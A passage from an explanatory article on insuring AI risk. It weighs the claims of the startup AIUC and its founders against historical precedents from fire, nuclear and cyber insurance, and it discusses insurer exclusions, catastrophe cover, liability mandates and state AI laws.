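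Rosanes notes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that some in the industry consider the warnings overstated and point out that AIUC gains when companies buy specialist cover. AIUC does have this interest, but insurers with no stake in the company are acting on the same concern. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, introduced forms that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers have filed for AI exclusions, and state regulators have approved over 80% of the requests.

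Some exclusions are very broad. W.R. Berkley's would remove cover for any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff could endanger the defendant's cover just by mentioning AI. An insurer may have approval for an exclusion without using it yet. AIG, for instance, has said it has no current plans to apply its own. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, warns that insurers may introduce filed exclusions at a later renewal with little notice. Some insurers already cap AI payouts below the policy's overall limit or require customers to disclose how they use AI.

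These exclusions create demand for explicit cover, which AIUC and several competitors sell. Armilla offers limits of $25 million or more, alongside $10 million of cyber cover from Chaucer. Rules agreed in advance determine which policy pays, according to Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage*. Testudo, another Lloyd's coverholder, relies on data about AI lawsuits. It also helps clients find and reduce their risks (Ross, 2026).

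Other insurers are adding AI to products they already sell. Cowbell, a cyber insurer, added AI factors to its risk ratings in July, and CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June. Proeve expects most specialist cyber agencies to follow Cowbell's approach. That would be a problem for AIUC, because a vendor that can add AI cover to its cyber policy may not want to spend money and several weeks earning a certificate first. AIUC would then have to rely on buyers who ask for the certificate itself.

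### Whether AI is insurable

CSIS judges AI by the Berliner criteria, nine tests that insurers have used since 1982 to decide whether a kind of risk is insurable. It draws on an assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, which found that generative AI fails three of them. It fails the test of maximum possible loss because one model can fail everywhere at once, and the test of information asymmetry because customers know much more than insurers about how they use AI. CSIS is inconsistent about the third test, naming loss frequency in one passage and average loss size in another. Both are hard to estimate. AI-related losses range from the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada owed over its chatbot's false advice to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

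CSIS considers information asymmetry the most basic failure and recommends that licensed independent bodies verify AI systems. Fathom, the non-profit that developed that idea, sponsored CSIS's research. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey are less worried, and argued in May 2026 that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a dedicated market will develop as it did for cyber insurance. CSIS replies that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that better data and verification would bring an AI market sooner.

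*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, finds that AI incidents are becoming less frequent per use while the worst ones are becoming more serious. From 2023 to 2025, an index of incidents roughly doubled each year while an index of usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. The paper warns that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. The worst incidents went from false refund advice to lawsuits over deaths. An insurer could therefore receive fewer claims per conversation and still pay out more in total. The paper argues that explicit cover with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards.

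Kvist has reportedly forecast a $500 billion market by 2030, and the July 2025 essay sets a goal of $500 billion of cover. The size of an insurance market normally means the premiums that customers pay in a year, while cover is the most that insurers could have to pay out. In the invented example, $5 million of cover cost $167,000, or about 3.3%. At that rate, $500 billion of cover would bring in about $17 billion a year in premiums, and $500 billion of premiums would require about $15 trillion of cover. Even $500 billion of cover would take 10,000 policies at AIUC's reported maximum of $50 million each. In 2026, Proeve called the market's total premiums "immaterial".

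## Whether insurers can make AI safer, and faster than regulation

The founders base much of their argument on history. In Transformer, Trout, Dattani and Kvist credit insurers with helping to make houses, electrical goods and cars safer. Trout has since added nuclear power. Insurers helped in all four areas, but other people and institutions did much of the work.

### Fire, electricity and cars

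Benjamin Franklin founded the Philadelphia Contributionship, a fire insurance mutual, in 1752. Philadelphia had had volunteer fire companies since 1736, when Franklin helped set up the Union Fire Company. The insurer's main contribution was to encourage brick construction and spread methods of fire prevention. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) explains why an insurer would do this when homeowners did not. A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours but gets nothing for protecting them, whereas an insurer that covers the whole street saves money on every house. The same logic applies to AI only where one insurer covers many of the people a failure could hurt.

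Underwriters Laboratories is the closest precedent for AIUC-1. Insurers funded it from 1894 to test electrical products, write standards and certify what passed. Manufacturers later paid for it through fees, the same arrangement that critics dislike in AIUC-1, and the laboratory kept its reputation for decades. But it had advantages that AIUC lacks, because a certified lamp does not change after it leaves the factory, and many cities wrote electrical codes into law, which gave manufacturers a reason to seek certification.

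The claim about cars is the weakest. Trout and the founders say the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers set up in 1959, contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the 20th century. About 24 people died per 100 million vehicle miles on American roads in 1921, about 5 in 1960 and about 1.5 in 2000. Most of the fall therefore came before the institute could have had much effect.

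Federal safety standards followed in the late 1960s. Charles Kahane of NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, estimated in 2015 that technologies associated with those standards saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. Some manufacturers installed the technologies before they had to, so not all of those lives were saved by the rules. Insurers also made cars safer by helping to bring about some of the rules. They lobbied for compulsory airbags, and when the government dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, the insurer State Farm sued and won in the Supreme Court in 1983.

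### Nuclear power and Three Mile Island

American utilities largely refused to build nuclear plants in the early years because they could not get affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 solved this by making insurance compulsory, capping the plants' liability and adding a government backstop. Insurers then pooled their money in what is now American Nuclear Insurers.

The owner of a nuclear plant buys $500 million of private liability insurance, and more than $16 billion in total is available after an accident, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator. Insurers provide about 3% of that total. The rest comes from a second layer, which the Congressional Research Service (2025) describes as self-insurance by the industry. If damage to the public exceeds $500 million, the owners of large reactors must contribute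 up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors, that comes to about $15 billion. Adding a 5% surcharge for legal costs and the insurers' $500 million brings the total above $16 billion.

In March 1979, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in the most serious accident at an American commercial nuclear plant. Private insurance paid for only part of the clean-up. NZPA-Reuter's *Nuclear clean-up to cost $1 billion* reported in 1980 that the utility put the cost at about $1 billion and said insurance covered $300 million. In 1981 GAO, Congress's auditor, reported that insurance had paid nearly all the bills so far, but it expected about $570 million of the total to be unfunded at the end of that year.

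Customers, taxpayers and the rest of the industry helped make up the difference. The utility's customers paid $246 million towards removing the fuel and the company paid $82 million, according to *Three Mile Island-2* by Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group that nonetheless took these figures from the company. The whole clean-up took 14 years.

Nuclear insurers have a better record on pricing. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites a 1981 study that inferred from their premiums that they expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The latest government report at the time had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

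American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown. At one meltdown per 400 reactor-years, there would have been about ten, so the plants probably became much safer. Trout gives insurers' inspections part of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, so the two effects are hard to separate.

### The warning from cyber insurance

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, and Josephine Wolff, who teaches cybersecurity policy at Tufts University's Fletcher School, think a more recent precedent, cyber insurance, should worry anyone who expects insurers to make AI safer. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), they predict that insurers will base AI premiums on a company's size and industry, as they mostly do in cyber insurance. If they do, spending more on safety won't lower a company's premium.

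The hopes for cyber insurance were much like AIUC's. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security held a meeting of experts on how to expand the market. Supporters expected insurers to use claims to learn which security measures worked, and to give discounts for them. They also argued, as AIUC's founders do, that insurers could adapt faster than regulators.

The market grew, but in Schwarcz and Wolff's view it did little for security. Companies kept many attacks quiet, so insurers lacked data, and attackers changed their methods whenever defences improved. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and many policyholders' premiums doubled or tripled. Insurers also relied on long questionnaires, but a company could truthfully say that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) while leaving it off on some old accounts.

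AIUC tests an agent by attacking it, so it need not rely on questionnaires. It is more exposed to another problem, described in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). Brokers and clients pushed cyber insurers to keep their checks light, and an insurer that insisted on thorough ones risked losing customers to a rival. Today, a vendor that can add AI cover to its cyber policy by filling in a form can likewise avoid thorough checks. Schwarcz and Wolff also doubt that anyone yet knows which AI safeguards an insurer should demand.

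They are less sceptical about self-driving cars, where they expect insurers to manage well because crashes are visible and frequent enough to provide data. For most other systems they want the government to require incident reports, audits and tests. The United States did not pass a law requiring critical infrastructure companies to report cybersecurity incidents until 2022, a decade after the meeting. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that earlier reporting would have given insurers better data too.

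### When insurance reduces harm

Trout's 2026 article replies directly to Schwarcz and Wolff. Trout works at AIUC but says that the research was finished before that job began and that AIUC did not fund it. The Centre for the Governance of AI and another AI safety organisation supported the work. Before joining AIUC, Trout consulted for the company, and while doing so wrote the Transformer article with two of AIUC's founders.

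Trout accepts that insurance can make people less careful, a problem known as moral hazard. The vendor in the earlier example could halve a 2% yearly chance of a $5 million loss by installing a $30,000 safeguard. Without insurance, the vendor would gain $20,000 a year on average by installing it, because its expected loss would fall by $50,000. With full insurance at a fixed price, the vendor would lose $30,000 by installing it. A deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays, would restore the incentive only if it were at least $3 million.

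In Trout's model, insurance can reduce harm overall only where companies were already taking too little care. The insurer's inspections, conditions and pricing must then reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. Trout thinks the leading AI developers have several reasons to take too little care. They are racing for market share. Each pays the full cost of its safety research while its rivals share the benefits, and one company's disaster would damage the reputation of all. Founders of young technology companies also tend to be overconfident.

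Evidence from other industries is mixed. Trout cites studies that found insurance increased small, frequent pollution but reduced rare, severe pollution, such as leaks from underground tanks. Car insurance can also lead to more deaths, but one study found that drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer.

Trout's research suggests that AIUC has started with the less promising part of the market. Insurers have limited scope to reduce accidents that hurt a product's own customers, because those customers can already punish the seller by leaving. They have more scope to reduce rare disasters that hurt outsiders, since the market does little to prevent them. AIUC mostly certifies and insures agents whose failures hurt the buyer or the buyer's customers. Trout does think insurers can help buyers in this part of the market recognise a safe product, but that supports AIUC's claims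 about adoption more than its claims about severe risks.

Trout argues that Schwarcz and Wolff's account of cyber insurance is out of date. Insurers now scan many policyholders' systems continuously and have agreed to require certain controls, including multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. Cyber insurance is also profitable. In 2017, when the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion of insured losses, claims came to only 32.4% of premiums.

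Insurers' profits show that they charged enough overall, which Schwarcz and Wolff do not dispute, but not that they charged careful companies less than careless ones. Trout replies that even a crude premium discourages reckless expansion, because it rises as a company deploys more AI. But such a premium would slow a careful developer as much as a reckless one.

The two sides largely agree about liability. If a company can escape blame by hiding evidence, its insurer may find it cheaper to pay for a lawyer than for safeguards. After some cyberattacks, lawyers supplied by insurers stopped investigators from sharing their findings even with the attacked company, in case the findings revealed negligence. Trout proposes making companies disclose more and holding developers liable for certain catastrophes regardless of fault. American states did something similar for workplace injuries in the 1910s.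 Insurers then sent inspectors and engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945.

Others share the founders' view that the market depends on liability law. In comments on a draft California report on frontier AI, Weil and Arnold (2025) wrote that insurance "likely will not work without liability".

### Losses too large for an insurer

When AIUC's founders published their essay in July 2025, readers on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, questioned whether anyone could insure a catastrophe. One compared this to insuring against a financial crash and thought the same problems would be even worse with AI. The objections were that no insurer could pay for the damage, that money would be useless if humans went extinct, that nobody could estimate the probability of something that had never happened, and that an insured company might take bigger risks.

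One of the essay's authors replied that somebody always carries the risk, so the question is who should. The author wanted private markets to price the risk and carry the first $10 billion or more of losses before the government stepped in. Insurers could test AI systems, run simulations and make policyholders share the cost of losses. The author agreed that nobody can insure against extinction, but argued that the safeguards insurers demanded against smaller catastrophes would also make extinction less likely.

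The $10 billion would have covered roughly the whole worldwide cost of the NotPetya cyberattack. It would have covered less than 0.1% of the coronavirus pandemic's cost to the United States, which was about $16 trillion by an estimate that Trout cites.

Insurers are also nowhere near offering $10 billion of cover. Based on conversations with them, Trout expects a few to offer a frontier developer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, at a yearly price of 6–10% of the limit. Trout expects the market to fail for limits much above $500 million. If insurers did offer $10 billion at the same rates, it would cost $600 million to $1 billion a year.

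Insurers have priced catastrophes reasonably well when they knew they were covering them, as with nuclear accidents, but badly when they had not considered the risk. Before September 11, 2001, they usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then withdrew terrorism cover or raised its price steeply. Silent cover, in which a policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes a risk, leaves insurers open to the same kind of surprise from AI. Trout recommends exercises in which insurers work through possible disasters.

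The economic case for a mandate is that a developer too poor to pay for a disaster would have little reason to buy cover, even if enough were on sale. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* imagines an AI system that kills a million people and bankrupts its maker. After bankruptcy, further deaths cost the company nothing, so it has no financial reason to prevent them. Using developers' 2025 finances, Trout found that a $20 billion claim would be unlikely to bankrupt Google or Microsoft but might well bankrupt smaller developers. For the largest companies, Trout therefore relies more on the race for market share and the other pressures described above.

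Trout would prefer developers to form a mutual insurer, with a legal mandate if they do not. The mandate would apply only to the few developers at the frontier and to specified catastrophes. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover, and the policy could not exclude dangers such as biological weapons or critical infrastructure failure. Developers could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it would be no more cautious than the parent. If they failed to form a mutual, the government could make insurers create a joint pool, though cover would probably cost more.

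A specialised insurer would have more time and reason to study these risks than a general one. Trout notes that even sceptics, including Schwarcz in earlier work, accept that specialists can reduce losses. But there are far fewer frontier developers than nuclear reactors, so each would bear a larger share of any loss they split. A $2 billion loss divided equally would cost about $21 million each for 95 reactors, compared with about $333 million each for six developers. The higher cost would give members a strong reason to watch one another, but could also make smaller developers reluctant to join.

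A single insurer for the whole industry might also resist higher safety standards. Under ordinary negligence law, courts often judge a company by what is normal in its industry, so if one company improved its safety practices, the others could become easier to sue. This is another reason Trout favours liability without proof of fault.

Even a well-funded mutual would leave some losses uncovered. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act. Trout warns that such schemes need careful pricing. The federal terrorism insurance programme charges insurers essentially flat rates, and only after an attack. There is evidence that this has created moral hazard.

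### Speed and reach

The founders' claim about speed is easier to test, because both AIUC and governments have acted since 2025.

| Measure | Timing | Who it applies to | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Launch in 2025 | Vendors that choose it | Safeguards, tests and a yearly audit |
| ElevenLabs' AIUC policy | February 2026 | ElevenLabs' voice agents | AIUC-1 testing before cover starts |
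| California's SB 53 | In force January 2026 | Large frontier developers | Reports on risks and safeguards |
| White House accord | Auditors due by December 31, 2026 | Six companies that agreed to it | Internal safety teams and outside auditors |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Public safety frameworks and incident reports |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Yearly independent audits |

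AIUC had a standard before any of these laws took effect. But its ElevenLabs policy, which AIUC called the world's first insurance for an AI agent, came a month after SB 53 took effect. AIUC's biggest lead is in audits. Vendors were earning certificates by May 2026, while Illinois's audit requirement does not start until 2028. That requirement is the first of its kind in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

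Governments can also move quickly without passing a law. The companies signed the White House accord on September 29, 2026, and have about three months, until the end of December, to hire their auditors, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). But the accord is voluntary, so it has the weakness that Kvist sees in developers' other promises.

AIUC-1 and the state laws also cover different companies. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law bind the developers of the most powerful models, whether or not their customers care about safety. AIUC-1 applies only to vendors that choose it, usually to win corporate customers. A quarterly update to AIUC-1 can improve a certified AI agent that handles refunds within months, but it doesn't bind a developer training a dangerous model.

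Insurance could eventually put more financial pressure on those developers than the current laws do. SB 53 limits the penalty to $1 million even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage, according to Schwarcz and Wolff. At the prices Trout heard from insurers, $300 million of catastrophe cover would cost a developer $18 million to $30 million a year. A 10% discount for better safety would save the developer $1.8 million to $3 million a year, more than the largest fine. But no law yet requires developers to buy that cover, and insurers would need a reliable way to decide who deserves the discount.
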